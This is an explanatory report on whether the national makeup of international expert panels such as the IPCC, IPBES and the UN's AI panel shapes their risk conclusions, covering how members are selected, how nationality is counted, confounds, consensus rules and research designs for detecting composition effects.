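# Does the national makeup of expert panels change their risk conclusions?

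## How international expert panels are staffed and how they reach conclusions

Governments that have to act on climate change, disease outbreaks or artificial intelligence (AI) often ask an international panel of experts how serious the risk is. The panel reviews existing research, then reports what it thinks the research shows and how confident it is. Whoever appoints the experts usually considers their nationality as well as their expertise, so that no region dominates.

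The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a report on cutting greenhouse gas emissions in April 2022. It had 278 authors from 65 countries, according to *IPCC AR6 made easy*, a guide from the German climate service centre GERICS. Delegates from member governments then met to agree the wording of its summary, and the meeting overran by two days. The summary grew substantially as governments tried to elaborate and reword its findings, according to Hughes in *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (2024). When a sentence in the summary is cautious, readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether the caution came from the authors' backgrounds, thin research or a delegate.

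A panel's national makeup is the share of its members who belong to each country, by a stated measure such as employer or citizenship. A composition effect is the difference between the conclusion a panel reached and the one it would have reached if only its members' nationalities had been different. A confound is anything that varies along with nationality and could produce the same difference, such as members' disciplines.

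A panel's national makeup could affect which risks it covers and how it words its certainty, including its hedges. It could also affect the final text, where a sentence may be kept, changed or cut depending on who has to agree to it.

### Who appoints, who writes and who decides

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member countries and recruits unpaid scientists for each round of reports. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, does similar work on the loss of species and habitats and follows much of the same procedure. Its authors are selected by a standing Multidisciplinary Expert Panel of 25 people, five from each UN region. IPBES also admits Indigenous and local knowledge alongside peer-reviewed science (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues,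 2025, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*), so it differs from the IPCC in the kind of evidence it considers as well as in the people who consider it.

The World Health Organization (WHO) works much faster. When an outbreak may amount to a "public health emergency of international concern", WHO's Director-General convenes an emergency committee under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on the cross-border spread of disease. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected country. The committee advises the Director-General, who makes the final decision. In 2021, WHO also set up a standing Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO) to advise on where new diseases, including COVID-19, come from.

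Two bodies report on AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's newer Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. That panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and is due to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

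| Body | Who nominates | Who selects | Who drafts | Who comments | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, observer organisations, the IPCC's elected officers | The officers of each working group | Authors; working group co-chairs lead on the summary | Experts, then experts and governments | Governments, line by line, on the summary |
| IPBES | Governments and stakeholder organisations | The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel | Authors | Experts and governments | Governments, line by line, on the summary |
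| WHO emergency committee | Governments, for the roster of experts; the affected country, for at least one seat | The Director-General | The committee, with WHO staff | The affected country may present its views | The Director-General |
| SAGO | Experts apply through an open call | WHO | The members | Experts whom the group invites | The group on its advice; WHO on its use |
| International AI Safety Report | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, for the advisory panel | The chair, for the writers | The chair and writers | The advisory panel and outside reviewers | The chair and writers |
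| UN AI panel | Experts apply through an open call; governments may nominate | The Secretary-General proposes; the General Assembly appoints | The members | Outside experts, informally; governments, in a dialogue | The panel |

Governments negotiate the exact wording only in the IPCC and IPBES. They influence the AI bodies mainly by choosing people, under rules that differ considerably. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel to share a nationality or an affiliation. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, can therefore each hold at most 5 percent of the seats. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific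 Panel* reports that the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity.

The advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report has one nominee from each invited country, whatever the size of the country's AI industry. The nominees come from different professions. According to the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, Brazil and India nominated professors, Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony, and the United States nominated a lawyer from its Department of Commerce. If the American and Brazilian nominees disagreed about a risk, either nationality or occupation could help explain why.

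### One IPCC report, from outline to approved summary

The IPCC has the longest and best documented procedure. Nationality can influence it in several ways, some through the authors and others through governments.

An IPCC report begins with scoping, in which a meeting of experts drafts an outline. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers nominate the experts, and the officers choose among them, considering geography as well as expertise. The Panel, meaning the member governments in plenary session, then decides whether to have a report and settles its scope and outline. The IPCC appoints authors only after both steps, so a gap in coverage may come from the outline. In that case, a different set of authors would have inherited the same gap.

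Each government submits a list of candidate IPCC authors through an office called its "focal point". Under the procedures that the IPCC (2013) still applies, the officers of the relevant working group choose from these lists, from those of observer organisations, and from other experts whose publications they know. They aim for a range of views, a balance of regions and of women and men, and a mix of new and experienced authors. Each author team should have at least one member from a developing country, and normally two or more. For chapters about a particular region, the IPCC should make every effort to find authors from that region.

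National makeup enters most directly when authors are selected, and the rules leave that selection to the discretion of a small group without making clear which one. A paper by the IPCC secretariat (2026) for the March 2026 plenary lists as unresolved whether selection belongs to the officers of each working group or to the whole IPCC bureau. In the current cycle, 664 authors from more than 100 countries were selected, according to the draft record of the October 2025 session (IPCC, 2026).

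At the drafting stage, authors assess published research rather than produce new results. They should identify competing views that have significant scientific support, and they may enlist contributing authors of their own choice. Nationality could matter through what people have read, whom they know and how freely they speak in a meeting held in English. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024) draws on unusually good access to this stage. Over the five years of the sixth assessment, the team attended twelve authors' meetings and conducted more than 200 interviews. They conclude that experts' origin, culture and training influence how they take part, and that authors from richer and poorer countries experience the work very differently. This is good evidence about participation but weaker evidence about conclusions, because authors can experience the work differently without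 changing a chapter's findings.

Experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, then experts and governments comment on the second. For its 2022 report on emissions, the IPCC counted 21,703 comments in the first round and 32,555 in the second. Governments sent another 4,954 in a last round, when they had the final draft and were reviewing its summary. Each government sends one integrated set of comments per report. Two to four review editors per chapter help the authors handle the comments, and the March 2026 paper raises the possibility that editors and authors come from the same places. Authors have to take account of comments but need not accept them, so an author from the commenting country could conceivably read its comments sympathetically.

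Governments have their most visible say at the end, when their delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The procedures describe this short summary as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", and it is the only part of a report that most people read. The delegates discuss and agree on each sentence, and authors attend to keep the summary consistent with the underlying chapters. Governments "accept" those chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without going through the wording. Authors may still amend an accepted chapter where it no longer matches the approved summary, so the approval session can also influence the chapters.

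Much of the bargaining happens out of public view, in smaller contact groups that take up sentences delegates can't agree on in plenary. The Quaker United Nations Office, which observed the 2022 session, reports in *IPCC 56th Session Mitigation of Climate Change FWCC interventions* that "most language evolution happens" in these groups. Observers could attend them only if no country objected, and could not speak. O'Reilly and her co-authors, who watched the approval plenaries online, found that delegates edit the text until they reach consensus, which sometimes makes it less clear. They also think this difficult process gives the summary an authority with governments that it would otherwise lack.

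The IPCC's *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (2013) commit the Panel to using its "best endeavours" to reach consensus. If delegates cannot agree on a report, they are to explain their differing views and can ask to have them recorded. Procedural disputes are settled under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which provide for voting. These rules give no country a veto, but in practice the Panel works by no-objection consensus, meaning that text stands only if no participant formally opposes it. One delegation can therefore hold up a sentence that all the others accept, and the number of countries on each side matters less than it would in a vote.

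The IPCC also seeks consensus on its own business. At its October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa, countries failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on both a budget and a timeline for the next reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that countries settled the 2027 budget in an online session in early December but put off the timeline again. After the March meeting, IPCC chair Jim Skea had said that in pursuing consensus "we strive in slightly different directions", according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok*.

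### The vocabulary of certainty

The IPCC requires its authors to express uncertainty in calibrated language, which consists of fixed terms that a panel ties to defined levels of probability or evidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current scheme, which has two scales. The likelihood scale is for outcomes to which authors can assign a probability.

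| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Additional terms for use where appropriate.

The probability ranges for these terms overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97 percent is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" at once. A team that settles on "likely" for that outcome is correct but makes a weaker claim than it could. "About as likely as not" also states a probability, and authors should not use it to mean that they have no idea.

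Authors use the confidence scale to rate how well founded a finding is, with five levels from very low through low, medium and high to very high. They first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a level of confidence. The levels have had no numerical values since 2010. Under the previous guidance, "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, "high" about 8 in 10, "medium" about 5 in 10, "low" about 2 in 10 and "very low" less than 1 in 10 (the old table is reproduced on martinhedberg.se, a personal website). According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), the IPCC dropped the figures after an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, warned against putting subjective probabilities on ill-defined outcomes. Authors should give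 a likelihood only where their confidence is high or very high.

In principle none of this depends on who the authors are, because evidence and agreement are supposed to describe the research literature, not the authors' own opinions. But under the guidance from Mastrandrea and colleagues, teams may assign different confidence levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement, and they may state an overwhelmingly supported finding as fact, with no qualifier. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC special reports, notes complaints that authors applied the scheme inconsistently in the fifth assessment.

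The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on a view once somebody has expressed it, and then to hold it too firmly. It suggests that each author write down a private estimate of the uncertainty before the discussion starts. If teams made and kept such notes, researchers studying the effect of nationality could also use them to see what authors from different countries thought before they heard each other.

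## What counts as a panel's national makeup

*How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023), an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, describes two experts with ties to more than one country. José Marengo Orsini, a climate scientist, was born in Peru, earned his doctorate in the United States and works in Brazil, whose government has always put forward his applications to the IPCC. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst in Paris, is a citizen of both France and Algeria. She first applied through the French focal point, which told her that the competition would be extremely tough and advised her to go through Algeria instead. She did so, with French support, and became an author of the 2022 report on emissions. The IPCC's records list her country as France and her citizenship as Algerian, so the country she is counted under depends on which column a researcher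 uses.

A panel's national makeup can mean its members' countries of citizenship, employment or training, or the governments that nominated them. Each could influence a panel for a different reason. Experts depend on their employers for pay, and those employers may depend on a government or an industry. Experts learn which methods to trust during their doctorates. Governments that nominate experts can leave out those they dislike, and Adam Standring, a sociologist who studies the IPCC, told Tandon that candidates in some countries have to be "friendly" to the government. Citizenship is harder to interpret. Citizens may feel loyal to their country or know how a risk affects people there, but someone who emigrated at eighteen may have little loyalty or local knowledge.

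### One panel, several counts

In the IPCC's current cycle, counting authors by citizenship gives different totals from counting them by where they work. Tandon (2025) found in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* that 42 percent of the authors work in the Global South, while 50 percent are citizens of countries there. British institutions employ 59 authors, the most of any country, but 28 of them are citizens of other countries, including Kenya, Chile and Spain. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens work outside India. Saudi institutions employ 13 authors, including one at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five of the 13 are Saudi citizens. The count of 13 is probably more useful to a reader worried about the influence of oil producers, because Aramco's foreign and Saudi staff have the same employer.

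The choice between citizenship and country of work made less difference to the totals for earlier reports. Tandon found that the two differed in more than 350 of roughly 4,000 author entries. Within that group, counting by citizenship instead of country of work raises the Global South's share from 23 to 38 percent. That moves only about 50 people, too few to alter the long-run trend. However, the IPCC has recorded the two separately only since its fifth assessment, so few of these cases could come from earlier reports.

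A panel can look less international when its members are counted by where they trained. Esteve Corbera and three co-authors (2016) examined the CVs of the people who wrote the IPCC's 2014 report on mitigation (cuts in greenhouse gas emissions). More of them had trained in the United States and the United Kingdom than anywhere else, although the official list spread them over a much wider set of countries. Corbera thinks the IPCC may be unable to fix this, because so many of the leading research centres are in the North. He also says the study was not meant to challenge the validity of the report's messages. Shared training could lead authors from different countries to judge evidence alike, but CVs can't show whether it did.

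IPBES has a similar pattern. Timpte, Montana and colleagues (2018) report in *Engaging diverse experts in a global environmental assessment* that about 80 percent of the experts IPBES selected in its first rounds had a PhD as their last degree, and that many of those from developing countries had earned it in Europe or the United States. They call this a form of homogenisation.

They also ran into the measurement problem themselves. Until 2017 the IPBES website listed each expert's affiliation and the government or organisation that nominated them. An update that year replaced both with gender and nationality. Anyone who repeated the count from the website afterwards would have been measuring something different, and could have mistaken the difference for a change in the panel.

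### The UN's AI panel counted twice

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists a country beside each of the 40 names on its AI panel but doesn't explain what the country stands for. It is almost certainly the member's nationality. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes the limit on seats as two members "from any nationality", and CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* calls one member a "French national" and another an "Ethiopian national", matching the list. The *Panel Members* page also has short biographies, most of which name an employer. For at least ten members, the employer's country differs from the listed one, and eight of these members appear in the table.

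| Member | Country the UN prints | Employer | Country of employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton University | United States |
| Aleksandra Korolova | Latvia | Princeton University | United States |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | Carnegie Mellon University | United States |
| Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | Washington University in St. Louis | United States |
| Rita Orji | Nigeria | Dalhousie University | Canada |
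| Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | University of Luxembourg | Luxembourg |
| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | ETH Zürich | Switzerland |
| Anna Korhonen | Finland | University of Cambridge | United Kingdom |

These eight people each have a different country printed beside their name. Four of those countries are in Africa, and six are in the Global South as Tandon defined it in 2025. Four of the eight people have employers in the United States and none has an employer in the Global South, though Bissyandé also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. The eight are not a random sample, since most of the other 32 members work in the country printed beside their name.

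Counting members by where they work still changes the makeup of the panel as a whole. The UN lists two members as American, the most its rules allow, but at least seven of the 40 members work in the United States: those two, the four in the table, and Silvio Savarese, an Italian who is a professor at Stanford and chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. Maria Ressa, the Filipino co-chair, also holds a professorship at Columbia University. China has two members by nationality, and the biographies show nobody from another country working for a Chinese institution. Under the nationality cap, the two countries therefore have the same number of citizens on the panel, but more than three times as many members work for American employers as for Chinese ones.

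The limit on members who share an affiliation applies to each institution, so it does little to limit how many members work in one country. Princeton has two members, the maximum, and Princeton University's *Two Computer Scientists Named to U.N. Panel on Artificial Intelligence* announced both appointments. Other American universities could also have two members each.

Even "country of employment" is ambiguous when the employer is a multinational. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, the Ethiopian member, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. A researcher could reasonably classify him under Ethiopia, Kenya or the United States.

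Institutions tend to claim panel members by employer. The UN lists Korhonen under Finland, but a senior university official called her a "fantastic representative" for UK research in the announcement from CHIA, the Cambridge centre she directs. ELLIS (2026), a network of AI researchers in Europe, presented the appointments of El-Assady and three others as a way for European expertise to reach the panel.

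The other two measures, training and nomination, mostly can't be applied here. Only a few biographies mention a doctorate. One is that of Juho Kim, who is South Korean by nationality and workplace but took his PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the training measure would classify him differently. The UN says that it gave "due consideration" to candidates whom governments put forward, but its list of members doesn't identify them.

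### How the counts have changed

The IPCC has become much less Northern when its authors are counted by their employer's country. Tandon put the Global South's share of authors at 11 percent in 1990, when about 20 countries took part, and at 38 percent in the cycle that ended in 2023, when 87 did. Much of the shift came from the United States, whose share fell from almost 30 percent to around 10 percent.

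The share rose again, from 38 percent in the previous cycle to 42 percent in the current one, but the two figures are based on different definitions of the Global South. The 2023 analysis counted all of Asia, including Japan, as the South and all of Oceania as the North. The 2025 analysis moved Japan to the North and the Pacific islands to the South. Japan had 175 author entries across the reports in the earlier analysis, far more than the Pacific islands, so the old method gave the South a higher share. The real increase between the two cycles is therefore probably larger than four percentage points.

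The gain is also uneven across subjects. The report on physical climate science has consistently had the smallest share of Southern authors. A chapter on cloud physics and one on crop losses are likely to differ in both the nationalities and the disciplines of their teams, so discipline is a serious confound in comparing them.

All these figures cover authors with formal posts and leave out contributing authors, whom chapter teams recruit to supply particular pieces of text or data. *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) covers the first four assessments and reports that 90 percent of contributing authors came from the industrialised countries listed in Annex I of the UN climate treaty. Contributing authors tend to be colleagues of the appointed authors or people in the same academic networks, and no regional balance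 requirement applies to them. A team whose appointed authors look regionally balanced can therefore rely on a much more Northern group for its material.

IPBES started later and with stronger commitments to diversity, yet its first expert groups had a similar imbalance. Timpte and colleagues examined the 2014 and 2015 selections and found that 34 percent of the experts came from the UN's "Western European and other" group, which includes the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Asia-Pacific had 21 percent, Latin America and the Caribbean 18, Africa 17 and Eastern Europe 10. Representation was more unequal among countries than among regions. Governments of 91 countries nominated 761 of the selected experts. Ten of those countries supplied 42 percent of the 761, with France supplying the most at 46 people, while 22 countries supplied one each.

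Much of this imbalance existed before selection. In the early calls, Western governments submitted between 40 and 62 percent of government nominations, depending on the expert group. The selectors could choose only from the people nominated, although they later gained a formal way to request more names where a region or discipline was missing. Organisations could also nominate people, which makes the regional totals harder to interpret, because many of these organisations had headquarters in Western countries but could nominate candidates from anywhere.

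#### The United States since 2025

In February 2025 Donald Trump pulled the United States out of an IPCC meeting in China on the current assessment. According to Earth.org, whose report Tandon cites, he also ordered scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the US Global Change Research Program to stop their work on IPCC assessments. The usual federal process for nominating authors was disrupted.

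Tandon counted 55 authors who work in the United States, more than in any other country except the United Kingdom. When Carbon Brief did the same count in 2018, it found 74. The American share of all authors fell from about 10 percent to about 8, but it had been shrinking for three decades, so the government's withdrawal can't explain the whole drop.

The effect on federal scientists is much clearer. NOAA, the US government's main climate agency, had supplied more authors to past IPCC reports than any other institution. It had eight in the 2018 count and one in 2025, and that person's entry notes a retirement date of April 30, 2025. The University of California, with five authors, is now the best represented American institution. NOAA lost nearly all its authors, though the change looks modest when measured by employer country.

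The IPCC could absorb this partly because observer organisations can nominate scientists whose own government is unhelpful. IPBES has less room to do this because, under its rules for assessments, organisations' nominees should make up no more than 20 percent of an expert group, although Timpte and colleagues found that the actual share was between 20 and 30 percent. They counted 25 selected nominees from the US government, the ninth-highest total. If a government with that many stopped nominating, organisations could replace only some of them without exceeding the limit further.

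### Presence and influence

The counts so far weight all authors equally, but coordinating lead authors have more influence than the rest of a chapter team. They run the chapter, combine the drafts into a single text and often help write the summary. The IPCC usually appoints two per chapter, one from a richer country and one from a poorer country, so leadership is formally split evenly. Hughes, whose research on the IPCC includes 41 interviews from 2010 to 2019, reports that every interviewee identified the richer country's author as the one who leads in practice.

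Money explains part of this. Authors from richer countries are more likely to have a research assistant who can search the literature, and their universities can afford the journals. Hughes also points to the technical support units, the offices that manage each working group's report. Each has between five and fifteen staff, the only people in the IPCC who work on a report full time. The government of the richer country's co-chair pays for the unit, which is generally based at that co-chair's institution. The co-chair from the poorer country can consult the staff but generally does not work in the same place. No member's government runs the office that supports the UN's AI panel, though Germany, Japan and Spain helped to pay for the work. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists a secretariat of UN staff and three drafters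 from the United Nations University, who answer to the panel on matters of substance.

Language also matters, since the IPCC conducts its proceedings in English. An IPCC task group on gender surveyed 1,520 contributors and received 533 replies. Tandon reports that 76 percent of respondents agreed that people who did not speak or write English well were treated with respect, and 65 percent agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully. Only 9 percent of the replies came from Africa, so the survey is weak evidence of African authors' views. Several authors also told Tandon about habits of conversation. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group on physical science, noticed that people raised in Europe or the United States would interrupt and disagree freely, while colleagues from some Asian cultures waited to be invited to speak. She hired a company to train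 her authors to run more inclusive discussions.

Some authors are treated largely as if they had little to contribute. Hughes quotes a coordinating lead author who complained of "politically correct appointments" and judged half the lead authors on one chapter of the 2007 assessment "not competent". A lead author from a developing country reported feeling welcome but out of their depth. By contrast, an African woman surveyed by Gay-Antaki and Liverman (2018) said she was as qualified as the others, confident and fluent in English, but "never listened to".

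The first two people attribute these authors' limited influence to a lack of expertise, while the third blames her colleagues. A chapter leader who assumes that certain authors have nothing to offer may never find out which explanation is right. The remarks are individual recollections, several more than fifteen years old, and they don't show how many authors have so little say. They do show that a team can add members from the Global South without giving them much control over the text.

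Long service can give an author more of that control, and not all long-serving authors work in the North. For the 2014 mitigation report, Corbera's team found that 85 percent of the 20 authors who published most with one another had worked on at least one earlier assessment, and half had worked on three or more. The institutions that connected them included Stanford University and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. But three of the eight people who Tandon found had written for the most IPCC reports work in Brazil or Mali. One of them, Marengo Orsini, has worked on eight reports and has served as a lead author, a coordinating lead author and a review editor.

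## What would show that makeup changed a conclusion

An author as experienced as Marengo Orsini probably influences what the IPCC writes. To attribute any of that influence to his nationality, a researcher would have to know what the report would have concluded if a comparable scientist from another country had taken his place, which nobody can observe.

Let C(m, x) be the conclusion of a panel with national makeup m and other circumstances x. The composition effect of changing the makeup from m to m′ is C(m′, x) − C(m, x). Researchers can usually observe only C(m′, x′) − C(m, x), where the circumstances also differ.

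It is hard to decide what belongs in x. Philosophers and statisticians have had the same difficulty with race, and Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that the problem is often that there are too many possible changes, each with different effects. A climate scientist born in another country would have gone to different schools and perhaps had a different career, while one who took a job in another country last year would differ much less. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose studying the elements of race separately, and researchers can do the same with measures of nationality.

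An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) rejects attempts to isolate the part of an outcome that is "due" to race. A similar objection applies to nationality, because if a comparison of Bangladeshi and Dutch scientists removed differences in schooling, language and local experience, little would distinguish the two groups except citizenship.

The objection is weaker for panels than for individuals, because selectors can't change a person's nationality but can appoint someone else. A workable rule is to hold fixed whatever the selectors could have kept the same while choosing members from another country. That includes the mandate, the date, the published literature, the decision rule and the members' disciplines. It also includes the members' training, unless training is how nationality is measured. The composition effect is then the difference between the conclusions of two panels that the selectors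 could have appointed.

### What can pass for a composition effect

Discipline is the best documented confound. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) found that doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than doctors who don't. If one country sends surgeons to a panel and another sends family doctors, their disagreement may look national. Occupation can also be a confound. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in UN consultations on AI governance, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A Kenyan official and a Canadian professor might therefore disagree because of their jobs.

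Shared institutional training, which many IPCC authors have, is another confound. Suppose all the African members of a panel on crop losses learned the same crop model at one Dutch university. Their estimates might be similar because of the model, and African scientists who trained elsewhere might give different ones.

The literature given to a panel can also affect its conclusions. *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) used 16 groups of family doctors and mental health professionals, all from England. The groups were more likely to agree with the research evidence when the organisers had given them a literature review. Two panels given different literature could reach different conclusions for this reason alone.

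A panel's mandate sometimes determines what it covers. The UN General Assembly restricted its AI panel to non-military uses, so the members' nationalities can't explain why a report leaves out autonomous weapons.

The date a panel finishes its work matters most in fast-moving fields. The United Nations panel's preliminary report cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the length increases to about three to eight times its starting value in a year. Two AI panels that finished a year apart would be assessing very different systems, regardless of who sat on them.

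Government approval can change a conclusion after the experts have written it. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes major emitters and fossil fuel producers weakening the summary of the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report at its approval session. The authors' nationalities did not change at that meeting, so a reader who compared only the published summary with another panel's could mistake the delegates' changes for an effect of the authors' nationalities.

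### How the decision rule changes the result

Even if members from two countries reliably disagree, replacing some of them may not change the panel's conclusion. Suppose a panel of twenty rates a risk on a 9-point scale. Twelve members from group A rate it 6, and eight from group B rate it 5. The selectors then replace A members with B members, one at a time, and nobody changes their rating.

| A members replaced | Members at 6 | Members at 5 | Mean | Median | Rating B can hold under no-objection consensus |
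|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 5.60 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 5.55 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 5.50 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 5.45 | 5 | 5 |

Three replacements lower the mean by only 0.15, from 5.60 to 5.45, but they lower the median by a full point because B goes from a minority to a majority. Under no-objection consensus, even a single B member could hold the text at 5 by objecting to anything higher, so B could do this both before and after the replacements. The important change under that rule is from no B members to one, and a study of B's share of the seats alone could wrongly conclude that B had no influence.

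A members can object too. If they refuse anything below 6, the panel has no agreed text, so the outcome depends on which wording has been proposed and who is willing to delay the others. By contrast, the UN AI panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, which makes it harder for one person to block a sentence.

The way a panel reports its ratings can also hide or exaggerate a shift. Medical panels that use the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method rate treatments from 1 to 9 and classify any median from 4 to 6 as "uncertain". A fall in the median from 6 to 5 would leave that label unchanged, while an equal fall from 7 to 6 would change the label from "appropriate" to "uncertain".

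A minority that can't change a report's main text may still affect other parts of it. IPCC lead authors must record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, according to slides by IPCC chair Jim Skea published by the European scientists' network ENSSER (2025). SAGO has recorded dissent in a footnote. A researcher who reads only the headline findings would miss these effects.

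### What each research design can prove

#### Headcounts

Counting members by country is the weakest design because it includes no data on conclusions. If a country had no members on a panel, the count rules out direct influence by its experts as members, but it can't show whether including them would have changed the panel's conclusions.

Headcounts also miss ties between members. *Is the panel fair?* (2024) examines panels that assessed research in Italy and finds that members of the first two had much closer links through co-authorship, journals and affiliations than a control group did. But the study leaves open how far those links distorted the panels' evaluations. National makeup is weaker evidence of bias than such links, so it can't establish bias on its own either.

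#### Comparing whole panels

Researchers can give panels from different countries the same cases, as they have done with American and British doctors. They can then compare the panels' conclusions directly, and they can give each panel the same question and literature. This design can't separate the effect of nationality from the effects of chance or other differences between the panels.

Chance can produce large differences between panels. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, drew three nine-member panels at random from one list of nominees for each of two procedures, balancing the specialties. All three panels for a procedure rated the same clinical scenarios. In 94 to 96 percent of scenarios, pairs of panels agreed on whether a heart operation to restore blood flow was inappropriate. For hysterectomy, one pair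 agreed in 88 percent of scenarios, but the other two pairs agreed in only 70 and 74 percent.

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when most answers are the same. Shekelle and colleagues therefore also calculated kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. For inappropriate use, kappa was 0.52 for the heart procedures and 0.51 for hysterectomy, which is only moderate agreement.

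If a French and a Japanese panel agreed on 75 percent of hysterectomy scenarios, that would be poor evidence of a national difference, because two of the three pairs of panels drawn from a single list agreed no more often than that. To show a national difference, researchers would need several panels from each country, and panels from different countries would have to disagree more than panels from the same country. In the studies Hutchings and Raine reviewed, judgments by people and groups from different countries differed in no clear pattern. This doesn't rule out national differences on particular questions, but it gives little reason to expect the same difference everywhere.

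#### Comparing members within one panel

Members of the same panel share a mandate, work at the same time and see much of the same evidence, so comparing them removes several confounds. Discipline is still a confound, and so is the influence members have on each other. RAND/UCLA panels reduce that influence by having members rate every case alone before they meet, then again after discussion.

The main weakness is the small number of members from each country. On the UN's AI panel, only China, Germany and the United States have two members, and 34 other countries have one each. It is impossible to tell a national view from a personal one when a country has one member, and hardly easier when it has two.

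Suppose the 40 members rated a risk on the 9-point scale and their ratings had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.5 points. A researcher comparing the two Americans with the other 38 would need a true gap in average ratings of about three points to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. With three Americans, the gap would still have to be about 2.5 points. Detecting a one-point gap between two countries would take about 36 members from each. A finding of "no significant difference" on a real panel is therefore almost no evidence that nationality doesn't matter.

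Researchers can get bigger groups by combining countries into the Global South and Global North. This tests for a difference between the two blocs, though, and opposite national effects within a bloc could cancel out.

#### Tracing edits between drafts

Researchers can compare drafts to see what a passage said, who asked for a change and what the authors did. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) does this for an IPCC summary by linking governments' comments to the authors responsible for each passage. Comparing drafts from before and after an approval session can also separate the authors' wording from the delegates'.

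Researchers can learn little from edits about risks that the first draft left out, and nationality may matter most in those omissions. Motives are also hard to infer, because authors who accept a comment from their own government may be favouring that government, or the comment may be good. Nobody assigns comments to authors at random, so researchers have to use statistics to rule out other explanations, such as the quality of the comment.

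#### Random assignment

Random assignment gives the strongest evidence of cause, and researchers can randomise either a country's name or the members of a panel. Weinberger's main example of randomising names is a study in which two economists sent employers otherwise similar CVs under stereotypically Black or white names and found discrimination in the responses. Crippa and Bayer used the same idea when they asked IPCC authors to judge comments and randomly varied which government had supposedly sent each comment. Such an experiment can show how experts react to a country's name, but not what members from that country would have known or argued.

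To test that, researchers could draw mock panels at random from lists of experts in two countries, with matching disciplines, and vary the national mix. The English experiment by Hutchings and colleagues gives an idea of the scale, although it compared groups of family doctors with groups of mixed professions, all in one country. It took 135 family doctors and 42 mental health professionals to fill 16 groups. Because people in a group influence each other, a test of group conclusions has 16 observations, not 177.

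Even a large trial of this kind would leave doubt about whether its result applied to real panels. Members of a mock panel don't spend years on a report or face a plenary of governments, and they have less reason to worry about their employers. If the mix of countries did matter, the trial also wouldn't show whether citizenship, training or something else was responsible.

### When new members bring new evidence

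Suppose a panel rates a flood risk at 5. The selectors then replace three members with Bangladeshi scientists of the same disciplines, who bring published studies in Bengali that nobody else had read, and the panel raises its rating to 7. Nationality and evidence both caused the rise, since the new members brought the studies. The rise is a composition effect because the studies were already available and the old panel would have missed them.

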